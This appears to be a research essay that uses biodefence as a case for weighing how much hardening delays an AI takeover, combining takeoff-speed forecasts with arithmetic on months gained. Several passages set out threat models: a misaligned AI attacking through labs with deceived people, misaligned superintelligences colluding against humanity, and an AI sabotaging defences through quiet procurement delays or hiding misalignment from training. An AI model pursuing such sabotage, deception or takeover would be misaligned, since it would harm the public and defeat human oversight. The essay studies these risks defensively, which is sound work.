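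### Why AI may help attackers first

The Institute for Progress argues that AI will make the timing worse because it speeds up attackers more than defenders. In its view, attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information, including the hands-on knowledge that skilled laboratory workers pick up over years, and defenders by a lack of physical things such as factories and buildings. AI supplies information much faster than factories.

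Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, three days after the virus's genome was published, and US regulators authorised it on 18 December. Designing the vaccine in an afternoon would have brought authorisation forward by less than three days, because testing, manufacture and approval took the remaining eleven months.

AI could shorten an attack much more than a defence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a defence programme needs 6 months of planning and paperwork and 18 months of manufacture and installation, while an attack needs 18 months of planning and 6 months of laboratory work. Without AI, both take 24 months. If AI makes the planning twenty times faster but doesn't speed up the physical work, the defence takes 18.3 months and the attack takes 6.9.

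The argument may overstate how much AI helps attackers relative to defenders. Attackers also need laboratories, equipment and materials, and the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little from chatbots. If unwritten skill is harder to pass on than the Institute for Progress expects, AI would speed up the attack less than in the example. The Lawfare article points out that AI also helps defenders, because the protein models that could help design a pathogen are already helping scientists find drugs. But a new drug must still go through trials and be manufactured before it strengthens the defences.

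The imbalance is worse if the attacker is a misaligned AI, which would already have the information and lack only the people or robots to do the laboratory work. Defenders' best response is to do their slow physical work before AI reaches that stage. During a two-year installation programme that starts today, AI makes two years of progress at the 2025–26 pace. If the programme starts when AI is progressing twenty times as fast, AI makes the equivalent of forty years of progress at the 2025–26 pace.

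### Half the population is much less than half the benefit

Partial installation is the most likely outcome, and it weakens the defences more than one might expect. Buterin's 18-fold cut in transmission assumes that everyone has cleaner air (a 4-fold cut), immediate warning to quarantine (3-fold) and stronger immune defences in the airways (1.5-fold). Suppose each measure reaches a random half of the population, and everyone mixes evenly.

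Cleaner air would cut transmission to a quarter for half the people and leave it unchanged for the other half, so the average would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 of the original. The same calculation gives 0.667 for quarantine and 0.833 for immune defences. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.347 of the original transmission, a reduction of about 2.9x.

| Share of people each measure reaches | Average reduction in transmission |
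|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6x |
| 50% | 2.9x |
| 80% | 7.3x |
| 90% | 11x |
| 100% | 18x |

Raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds more protection than raising it from zero to 80%, but the last tenth of buildings and people is usually the most expensive to reach. Cutting transmission by a factor of 2.9 would roughly stop a virus as contagious as the original strain of Covid-19, which had an R0 of 2 to 3 by most estimates. With measles at an R0 of 12, each case would still lead to about four more.

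The result also depends on who gets the measures. If the same half of the population had all three and the other half had none, the average reduction would be only 1.9x. Rich countries would probably install everything before poor countries installed anything, so the world could be closer to this case than to the random one. If unprotected people also mixed mainly with one another, the disease would spread among them almost as if there were no defences.

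Partial adoption weakens respirators less than it weakens Buterin's three measures, because a mask protects its wearer whatever everyone else does. If a government can afford masks for only a tenth of its people, it can give them to those who run the power stations and hospitals, and this may keep the country functioning through an epidemic it cannot stop.

### A schedule for three takeoff dates

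How much hardening counts depends on when AI reaches the old bar. The table covers takeoffs that begin one, three and six years after late 2026, on the assumption that AI reaches the old bar at the start of each. The entries are rough judgements based on the times above.

| Defence | Late 2027 | Late 2029 | Late 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | A few million, plus whatever governments order early in 2027 | Most workers, in countries that commit by 2028 | Most workers, if governments replace old stock |
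| Sequencing for early warning | A first version where governments pay for it now | Working networks in richer countries | Wide coverage |
| Vapours and improvised filters for emergencies | Untested, so no | Yes, if trials go well | Yes |
| Far-UVC and better permanent air systems | Ordinary filters where owners already have them | Some hospitals and other priority buildings | Perhaps half of shared indoor space |
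| Vaccines for a new pathogen | About as fast as for Covid-19 | Somewhat faster | Perhaps near 100 days for familiar kinds of virus |

If the takeoff begins in late 2027, almost all the defences that could help are already in storage or on order. A government preparing for that case would buy respirators and fund sequencing, and could reasonably ignore far-UVC. If it expected to have six years, far-UVC trials would be among the most urgent things to fund, because each year of delay in starting them delays every later step.

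Two of Buterin's three factors are missing from the first column. Devices that detect an infection within hours, and safe treatments that strengthen the airways' defences, are still in development. If by late 2029 cleaner air reached a fifth of the population, rapid testing reached a third and airway treatments reached nobody, transmission would fall by a factor of 1.5. Reaching half the population with all three by late 2032, which seems optimistic, would give the 2.9x reduction above.

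The illustrative average margin of 0.55 years of progress assumed that the defences were fully in place, so it has to be reduced to reflect the chance that they won't be. If the chance of having them fully in place were 10% by late 2027, 40% by late 2029 and 70% by late 2032, the expected margins would be about 0.06, 0.22 and 0.39 years, or roughly three, eleven and twenty weeks of progress at the 2025–26 pace. These percentages are invented, and treating each defence as either present or absent is crude. A reader who thinks governments will keep giving clean air and masks low priority should use lower percentages.

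### Whether AI could do the installing

The schedule assumes that people do the work at roughly their normal speed. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin argued that this assumption would be wrong in the world of *AI 2027*. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest AI will be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. He accepted that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in the real world.

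Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare defences against any particular strategy, including biological weapons, quickly enough. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. He also thought progress would be so fast that a rival six months behind probably couldn't protect against the stronger AI, which could find a strategy the defenders had missed or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than that.

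Tom Davidson replied that rolling out physical infrastructure would take years, and so would a takeover, so being six months behind seemed fine.

Kokotajlo and Davidson could disagree so sharply about the same six months because the size of a six-month lead depends on the progress multiplier. At the 2025–26 pace, the lead is half a year of progress, and the second-best AI would be nearly as good as the best. At twenty times that pace it is ten years of progress, which makes Kokotajlo's fear that the leader would think of something the defenders had not much easier to believe. Davidson's reply depends on the attacker also having to wait for slow construction. In *AI 2027* it does, since the AI spends years building a robot economy before it attacks, and defenders who were six months behind could install many filters in that time. An AI that could win using existing laboratories and hired or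 deceived people would not have to wait, so slow construction would hurt only the defenders. The second-strongest AI is therefore a reasonable source of help only if a takeover needs an industrial build-up.

The second-strongest AI also has to be on humanity's side. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that if several superintelligences were misaligned and none was aligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson concluded from the exchange that Buterin's argument is a reason to oppose merging all advanced AI development into a single project, because a merger removes the second-strongest AI.

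Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, was sceptical for a less technical reason. He said that people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead should explain why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions appeared. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences. The 2.7 million respirators suggest that governments did learn something, but reaching 9% of a modest target several years after a pandemic that killed millions fits his view better than Buterin's.

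### Defence work that goes quietly wrong

Using AI to speed up the schedule raises the worry about sabotage again. Davidson's check compares an AI's defence ideas with those of human experts. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed, he would then train the AI against holding back, in the hope that the lesson would spread to its other work. This training might remove the misalignment, or it might teach the AI to hide it better, which is the problem Christiano describes with penalties for cheating.

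Kokotajlo explained his doubts by comparing the situation with the public's view of OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI might do to avoid gathering unaccountable power, and quite possibly it is doing none of them, yet there has been no outcry. Finnveden answered that an AI company's staff have much more control over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He compared the staff instead to the government and most of civil society acting together, which would have a real effect. Kokotajlo accepted the point, but he had been picturing a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried mainly about competitors, terrorists and China.

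Comparing lists of ideas would also miss delay, the simplest form of sabotage. An AI that managed purchasing could propose all the right projects and then let the respirator contract slip by eight months through a supplier dispute, a failed quality test and a revised specification. Large public projects often slip this way unintentionally, so the delay would not look suspicious. Human managers could guard against it by splitting each order between suppliers that do not rely on the same AI, and by checking deliveries themselves. Placing the order before AI systems manage the purchasing would be easier still.

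## Choosing how fast AI capability might climb

Some forecasters expect AI systems that do AI research to make decades of progress in a year. Others expect progress to continue at about its present pace, because research will still have to wait for chips, experiments and factories.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Developers improve AI partly by training it with more computing power (compute) and partly by finding more efficient algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, training a system of a given ability takes half as much compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. So far, AI systems' scores on broad collections of tests have risen by a roughly constant amount each time effective compute doubled.

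A more capable AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable still. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady improvement has needed ever more research effort. For AI progress to accelerate by itself, AI systems must add to research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

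The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down because ideas were running out or some other input was scarce. The paper calls AI progress that keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed "self-sustaining acceleration".

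### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Whether AI progress can accelerate in this way depends on three quantities:

- r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- s is the number of points by which AI capability rises, on an index of test scores, when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
- u is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by one point, because the better AI does more of the work.

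Suppose research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency then rises by r per cent, capability by r × s points, and research effort by a further r × s × u per cent. If that further rise is more than 1%, each trip round the loop adds more than the one before, and progress accelerates by itself. The condition is therefore

r × s × u > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many tests. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points on this index. The condition then requires u to be more than 1 ÷ 0.065, or about 15, so each extra point of capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

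They estimate that the real figure since early 2025 has been about 9%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of the 16 points multiplies to about four. That makes r × s × u about 0.6, well short of 1. The true value is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and engineering is only part of research.

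The conclusion is sensitive to r. By one cited estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that were right while research inputs only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But the tenfold estimate fits badly with the index. Since training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, tenfold algorithmic gains would imply that the index rises about 25 points a year, while threefold gains would imply about 17. The index has been rising by about 15.

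The value of u is probably growing too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the condition could hold within a few years even if it does not now.

A product below 1 can still speed up progress. At 0.6, every 1% that people add to algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%, so algorithms could end up improving 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. With compute growing as before and supplying about half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and the gain over 2025 and 2026 would be smaller.

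### Chips, experiments and training runs

The condition can hold for a while and then fail, because r, s and u all change as research changes. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of the original, and even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving and then progress is limited by the rest.

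Something similar happens to researchers' time. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that an AI that matched the best human coder and worked far faster would make coding about 100 times as fast but AI research as a whole only about 5 times as fast, since people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and argue about the results. If coding took 80% of a project's time, for example, making it 100 times as fast would make the whole project only about 4.8 times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

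Experiments need chips, and hiring a million AI researchers would not increase the supply. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute on experiments and other development runs, and about 10% on the final training runs of its products. A crux of the debate is whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

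New algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern continued, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms and have to wait years for enough chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues offer a different explanation, that researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because growing compute gave them a reason to look. In that case, AI researchers short of chips might look for algorithms that suit the chips they have.

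Training a new system from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training time and expensive experiments could slow progress, but they find possible workarounds that would still allow a runaway loop.

### Forecasts of takeoff speed

In 2023, Tom Davidson built an early formal model of takeoff based on compute. He used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute developers would need to train human-level AI. He then divided AI research into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing them all, with a smaller gap meaning a faster takeoff. With Davidson's settings, the model put human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures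 Model* (2025), newer data bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In later work, Davidson and Daniel Eth ask what happens when AI does all AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. They conclude that the resulting software feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated how much AI adds to research that people still lead, so both papers could be right if AI's contribution jumps when it takes over the last human tasks.

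Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast, which accompanied *AI 2027*, is the most aggressive of the major models. For each of four milestones, they estimated how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress and how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Median time for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
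| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years |
| Vastly better than the best human AI researchers | 250x | 95 years |
| Vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000x | |

People would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. AI would make that work 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end, cutting it to about four months. Repeating the calculation for each stage gives a median of about one year for the whole climb. The human times assume that nobody adds chips or staff, so researchers slow down as ideas run out, and 95 years of such work would produce far less progress than 95 years at the 2025–26 pace. The numbers come mostly from judgement, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million.

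The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a model that also includes growing compute and the cost of experiments. The model emphasizes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. How fast capability climbs depends mainly on whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less time than the last. With a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take about nineteen months if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as *AI 2027* assumed, and thirteen years if each takes 1.2 times as long.

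With Eli Lifland's median settings, better research taste alone gives the slow version, in which each doubling takes 20% longer. But he was very unsure of the settings. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the earlier forecast. In this model, growing compute also drives progress, even when better taste alone would not. Lifland's own forecast was a little faster than the model's, mainly because the model leaves out AI's ability to design and build chips. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task, would arrive within a year of AI that fully automates coding, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years.

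In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to base its forecast dates partly on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that engineers would be about twenty times as fast when AI could do all the coding. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full coding automation in the spring of 2028. The new version of the project's model also simulates the training runs that developers need before they can use a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, went further and gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the climb from full coding automation to expert-level AI take at least six months.

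In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the median length of that climb at about 1.25 years. He defined expert-level AI as AI better than the top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. His median dates for the two milestones were 2032 and 2035. The gap between those dates is longer than his median climb because the wait for the first milestone and the climb itself could both turn out to be very long, and the median of two such skewed waits added together is later than the sum of their medians. Subtracting one median date from the other therefore tends to make takeoff look too slow.

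The project's forecasts since August assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so the real pace could be slower.

In an interview recorded in February 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast how fast AI progress would be once AI could do all the work of an AI company. His median guess was about 20 times as fast as before, for a few months or years. But he also thought there was about a one in four chance that progress would be barely faster, or slower, most likely because research would be short of compute.

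His other median estimate, which gives a better idea of the pace over a year, was that algorithmic efficiency would rise between 100,000-fold and a millionfold in the first year after full automation. At the earlier rate of tripling each year, that would take about ten to thirteen years. If compute grew as before and supplied half of AI progress, overall progress that year would be roughly six or seven times as fast as before, well below the headline 20.

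### What the measurements show so far

The Epoch index is the clearest measure of the current pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year. Estimates of the yearly rise for different periods since 2024 range from about 14 to 16 points, and they show no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

Another common measure is the time horizon. The testing organisation METR defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has recently been doubling about every four months, faster than before 2024, which could be an early sign of takeoff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards a more ordinary explanation, that companies greatly increased one kind of training in 2024 and cannot keep increasing it at that rate once it uses most of their training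 compute. He also worried that METR would soon be unable to measure such long tasks, so nobody would be able to see whether horizons were rising sharply. In May 2026, METR said that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Engineers and researchers report large gains from AI, but their reports are hard to interpret. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Experienced programmers were slower with AI in an experiment METR ran in early 2025. A later METR study found them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

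AI models are getting better at tests of research judgement. Anthropic compared its models with its own staff at choosing what to do next in AI research. Models released in 2025 beat the staff about half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, on tasks whose answers people can check. However, much of research consists of deciding what to do when nobody will know the right answer for months.

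The overall pace has changed much less than these figures might suggest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. That month, the writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His criticism is strong against claims that a takeoff has begun but weaker as a forecast, because faster coding would first lead to more experiments, and better models would follow only after someone had found useful results and trained on them. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may also be helping to keep the pace steady.

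Forecasters with no stake in these models thought a sharp acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (amateurs who forecast to a professional standard) gave 8%. Both figures predate the models of 2026 and are weak evidence about the 2030s.

### Robots, factories and laboratories

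All these figures concern AI research or tests that a computer can run. A takeover also requires physical work, such as keeping the power on, so an AI's ability to take over could climb more slowly than its ability to improve algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, such as writing faster code, from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy. They expect an acceleration to reach narrow, easily checked tasks first. In mathematics and software, an AI can get feedback in seconds, so it can practise millions of times. Growing cells takes days, which allows far fewer attempts.

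Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to be better than any human expert at all remote computer work, probably by the early 2030s. She thought AI systems might then take a year, or perhaps two, to control enough machines to make more of themselves, which would require running chip factories, repairing equipment and gathering raw materials. She was very uncertain how hard this would be, but noted that robotics was advancing quickly, helped by the same large models and vast amounts of data that have driven progress in chatbots.

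Cotra acknowledges leaning towards the faster side of this debate. Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. People who expect little change point out that rich economies grew by about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, radio and computers, and that every story about a sudden boom has overlooked some obstacle. People who expect an explosion point to a longer history, in which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to 2% today as more people found more ideas. They argue that machines able to do all the work of making more machines could restart that process, and that the obstacles people name would keep growth well below 1,000% but still let it exceed 2%.

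If a takeover had to wait for a robot economy, Cotra's year or two would be a delay that better software could shorten, by helping to design the robots, but not remove entirely. But an AI might not have to wait. Greenblatt thought that fast, well-coordinated AIs no smarter than people could in principle mount a devastating attack and then rely on human supporters or enslaved people to keep industry running until they had robots. It is not clear that this would work, and a cautious AI might prefer to wait for the robots.

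The relevant multiplier for biodefence is therefore the one for whichever ability limits a takeover. If that ability is running factories or laboratories, the multiplier could be far below the speed-up in AI research, but it could be close to that speed-up if hired or deceived people can do the physical work.

### The three reference cases

The reference multipliers of 1, 4 and 20 cover most of the range in dispute. The table assumes that the Epoch index rises 15 points a year at the 2025–26 pace, that compute supplies half of that progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate.

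| Case | Progress multiplier | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Index points gained per year | Time to repeat the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | none | 15 | about 13 months |
| Middle | 4 | 7x | 60 | about 3 months |
| Fast | 20 | 39x | 300 | under 3 weeks |

The slow case would seem likely to someone who thinks that research is limited by chips and experiments, and that AI coders mostly let researchers start waiting for them sooner. It fits every measurement of overall pace up to late 2026. It is also the natural case for an AI that reaches the old capability bar before AI research is fully automated. The multiplier could be below 1, however. Lifland expects growth in compute and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s if human-level AI has not arrived by then. Local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel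 at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The middle case would suit people who expect full automation to make a large difference but think that training runs and scarce compute will absorb much of the gain. Greenblatt's estimate for the first year, converted to cover all AI progress, is somewhat above it. The multiplier can reach this level even if the feedback loop is not self-sustaining. A product of 0.86 in the formula above would eventually make algorithms improve about seven times as fast as they would without AI, although the gain over 2025 and 2026 would be smaller.

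A multiplier of 20 would require either a self-sustaining loop in software or much faster chipmaking. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast would put the multiplier well above 20 in the later part of takeoff, as would many of the fastest simulations in the model that replaced that forecast. Greenblatt guesses a multiplier of 20 for research itself, which is closer to 10 for overall progress if compute grows as usual. A few weeks or months at this pace is more plausible than a whole year, because a year would add 300 points to an index that stood at 161 in August 2026.

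For AI that reaches the bar while companies are handing their research over to it, the middle case looks like the best single guess, but few of the models justify confidence in it. The choice of case makes a twentyfold difference to how long a given margin lasts, so working out the answer for all three is safer.

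## Converting a higher bar into weeks, months or years

The time AI takes to cover the margin depends on how fast AI is improving. At a steady pace, it is the margin divided by the pace. The conversion is harder if AI progress speeds up, if nobody knows the pace in advance, or if the AI can choose when to attack.

### A steady pace

With a margin of M years and a progress multiplier s, the time bought is M ÷ s years. The table gives the result for margins of one and two years, and for two smaller margins of 0.06 and 0.39 years. The smaller margins allow for the chance that the defences will not be ready if takeoff begins in late 2027 or late 2032.

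| Margin, in years of progress | Slow (s = 1) | Middle (s = 4) | Fast (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3 weeks | 5 days | 1 day |
| 0.39 | 20 weeks | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| 1 | 12 months | 3 months | 18 days |
| 2 | 24 months | 6 months | 5 weeks |

If AI progresses at a steady pace, doubling the margin adds as much time as halving that pace, but not if progress is accelerating.

### A pace that rises along the way

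If AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, each gain in capability can speed up the next one. AI would then cover the far end of the margin faster than the near end. In a simple model of this, the multiplier is s₀ when AI passes the old bar and doubles with every further k years of progress. With s₀ = 1 and k = 0.5, AI improves at the 2025–26 pace when it passes the old bar, at twice that pace after half a year of progress, and at four times that pace after a full year of progress.

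The margin can be divided into pieces that would each take AI six months at the 2025–26 pace, or three months at twice that pace. AI's pace doubles over the course of the first piece, so that piece takes 4.3 months. AI covers each later piece at twice the speed of the one before, so the second takes 2.2 months and the third 1.1. A one-year margin contains two pieces and gives 6.5 months, and a two-year margin contains four and gives 8.1 months. However large the margin, the total can't exceed 8.7 months, twice the time the first piece takes.

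The same reasoning gives a formula for any values. When AI is p years of progress past the old bar, the multiplier is s₀ × 2^(p/k), so AI needs dp ÷ (s₀ × 2^(p/k)) years to cover a tiny further step dp. Adding up these steps from 0 to M gives

time bought = k ÷ (s₀ × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−M/k)),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. As M grows, the part in the last pair of brackets approaches 1, so no margin can buy more than k ÷ (s₀ × ln 2) years. The next table uses s₀ = 1.

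| The pace doubles every | Margin of 0.5 years | Margin of 1 year | Margin of 2 years | Most that any margin can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years of progress | 4.3 months | 6.5 months | 8.1 months | 8.7 months |
| 1 year of progress | 5.1 months | 8.7 months | 13.0 months | 17.3 months |
| 2 years of progress | 5.5 months | 10.1 months | 17.3 months | 34.6 months |
| Never | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | no limit |

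If AI is already improving at four times the 2025–26 pace when it passes the old bar, every figure in the first three rows falls to a quarter of its value. With k = 0.5, a one-year margin then adds 1.6 months, a two-year margin adds 2.0 months, and no margin adds more than 2.2 months.

Nobody knows the right value of k, and the formula assumes faster acceleration than some fast forecasts do. In the formula, each doubling of the pace takes half as much calendar time as the last, whereas *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 0.7 times as long as the last. If the pace first doubled in 4.3 months and later doublings followed the 0.7 rule, the limit would be about 14 months instead of 8.7.

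The acceleration would also have to stop at some point, because algorithms cannot improve forever and chips take time to make. If it stopped when the multiplier reached 20, every further year of margin would buy another 18 days, so there would be no absolute limit on the time bought. But a margin of three years would still buy only 8.7 months, less than three weeks more than a margin of two years.

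Progress could instead slow down, perhaps in the 2030s, if companies can no longer keep adding chips and staff at the present rate. If the pace halved with every two years of progress, a one-year margin would last 14 months and a two-year margin almost 35. A large margin is therefore worth more than the simple division suggests if AI progress slows, and less if it accelerates.

### Why the position of the old bar matters so much

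If the pace of AI progress doubles with every half-year's worth of progress at today's rate, the time bought by raising the bar depends on how far the old bar is beyond today's systems.

| Progress AI must make from today to reach the old bar | Multiplier when AI gets there | Bought by a one-year margin | Bought by a two-year margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.5 months | 8.1 months |
| 0.5 years | 2 | 3.2 months | 4.1 months |
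| 1 year | 4 | 1.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 12 days | 15 days |

Doubling the margin from one year to two increases the time bought by 25%. If the old bar lies one year of progress further away, the time bought falls by 75%. So under acceleration, the time bought depends more on where the old bar lies than on how far the defences raise it.

A low bar still brings the danger sooner. If the old bar lies a year of progress ahead, AI reaches it in 6.5 months and the raised bar in 8.1 months. If AI can already reach the old bar, the danger has begun, and the defences are worth more only because there is more danger for them to reduce.

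A reader's view of the biological route therefore affects the answer twice. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that fast, well-coordinated AIs no smarter than people could in principle take over, AI could reach the old bar before or soon after research is automated, and a one-year margin could add months. If a takeover requires AI far more capable than people, AI will probably reach the bar late in an acceleration, and the same respirators and filters would add days.

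The starting multiplier may already be above 1. METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

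That figure must be converted before it goes into the formula, because METR's baseline is older than the one used here. If the pace was 1 until the end of September 2025 and 1.9 for the next fifteen months, it averaged about 1.6 over 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's current pace would then be only about 1.2 times the average. Measured against the steadier progress of public models, it could be closer to 2. A starting value of 1.2 shortens all the times in the first three rows of the earlier table by a sixth, and a value of 2 halves them.

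Mowshowitz extrapolates from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI systems able to develop their own successors without human help may be less than a year away. METR was more careful. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information, and it said it might be missing important ones. Other readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

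### Averaging over speeds nobody can predict

Suppose a planner expects a one-year margin and gives the slow case a probability of 50%, the middle case 30% and the fast case 20%. These weights are illustrative. The average time bought, in months, is

0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 7.0.

The slow case accounts for six of the seven months in the average, or about 85%. The middle case adds 0.9 of a month and the fast case less than four days. More pessimistic weights of 20% on the slow case, 50% on the middle case and 30% on the fast case would lower the average to 4.1 months, and the slow case would still account for 59% of it.

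The planner has to convert each case into time before taking the average. Averaging the speeds first gives a multiplier of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.7 with the original weights, and a year divided by 5.7 is 2.1 months, less than a third of the right answer. The error arises because time depends on one divided by the speed. A very high speed in one case can remove at most the time that case would have contributed, but it can raise the average speed without limit.

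Even the right average, seven months, is a poor guide to any particular plan, because none of the three cases lasts exactly that long. A team that needs six months to finish a piece of work has a 50% chance of getting enough time and a 50% chance of getting three months or less.

The margin and the speed are also likely to go together. Takeoff in the 2030s would give governments longer to install the defences, and it might well be slower, if it happens because chips, money or ideas have been harder to come by. To see the effect, pair the slow case with the 0.39-year margin expected by late 2032, the middle case with the 0.22 years expected by late 2029, and the fast case with the 0.06 years expected by late 2027. The average is then

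0.5 × 4.7 + 0.3 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.04 = about 2.5 months.

If margin and the speed of AI progress were independent, the same numbers would give an expected delay of only 1.9 months. With the two linked, the slow case accounts for more than 90% of the expected delay, because governments have time to install their filters and each unit of margin gives the most time. In the fast case, which frightens people most, biodefence as governments now fund it would delay takeover by about a day.

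The 2.5 months also averages in the earlier illustration's 50% chance that another route to power was already as easy as biology, in which case hardening gains no time at any speed.

### An AI that chooses its moment

The calculation so far assumes that a takeover attempt comes as soon as AI passes the bar. A misaligned AI that could plan would have some choice about whether and when to attack.

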